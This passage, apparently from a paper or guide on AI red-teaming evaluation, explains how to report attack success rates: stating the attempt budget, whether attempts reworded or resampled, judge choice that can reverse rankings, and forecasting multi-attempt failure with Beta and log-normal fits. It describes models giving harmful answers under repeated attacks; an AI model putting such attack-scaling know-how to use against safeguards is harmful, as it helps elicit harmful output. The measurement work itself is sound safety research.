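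The claim should also state the attempt budget, because even the ranking of two models can depend on it. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when they sampled few answers per request, but to more requests when they sampled more than about 1,000 answers per request. The claim should also say whether each attempt used a new wording of the request or only sampled a new answer, and whether later attempts built on earlier ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting both per-attempt and cumulative results, along with what the testers did after an early success.

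The prompt population includes the source of the prompts and the attack, model and judge the testers used. Changing only the judge can reverse a comparison. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack ranked first of eight under keyword matching, with a 96.0% success rate, but last under a judge based on Qwen3, with 2.7%.

Any figure for more attempts per prompt than were tested also needs forecasts from at least two named distribution families. For the earlier example with a mean of 0.1 and a second moment of 0.03, a claim might read: "With this attack, model and judge, 17% of random prompts from this benchmark failed at least once in two independent attempts. For 1,000 attempts per prompt, we forecast 87% with a Beta distribution and 99.95% with a log-normal."
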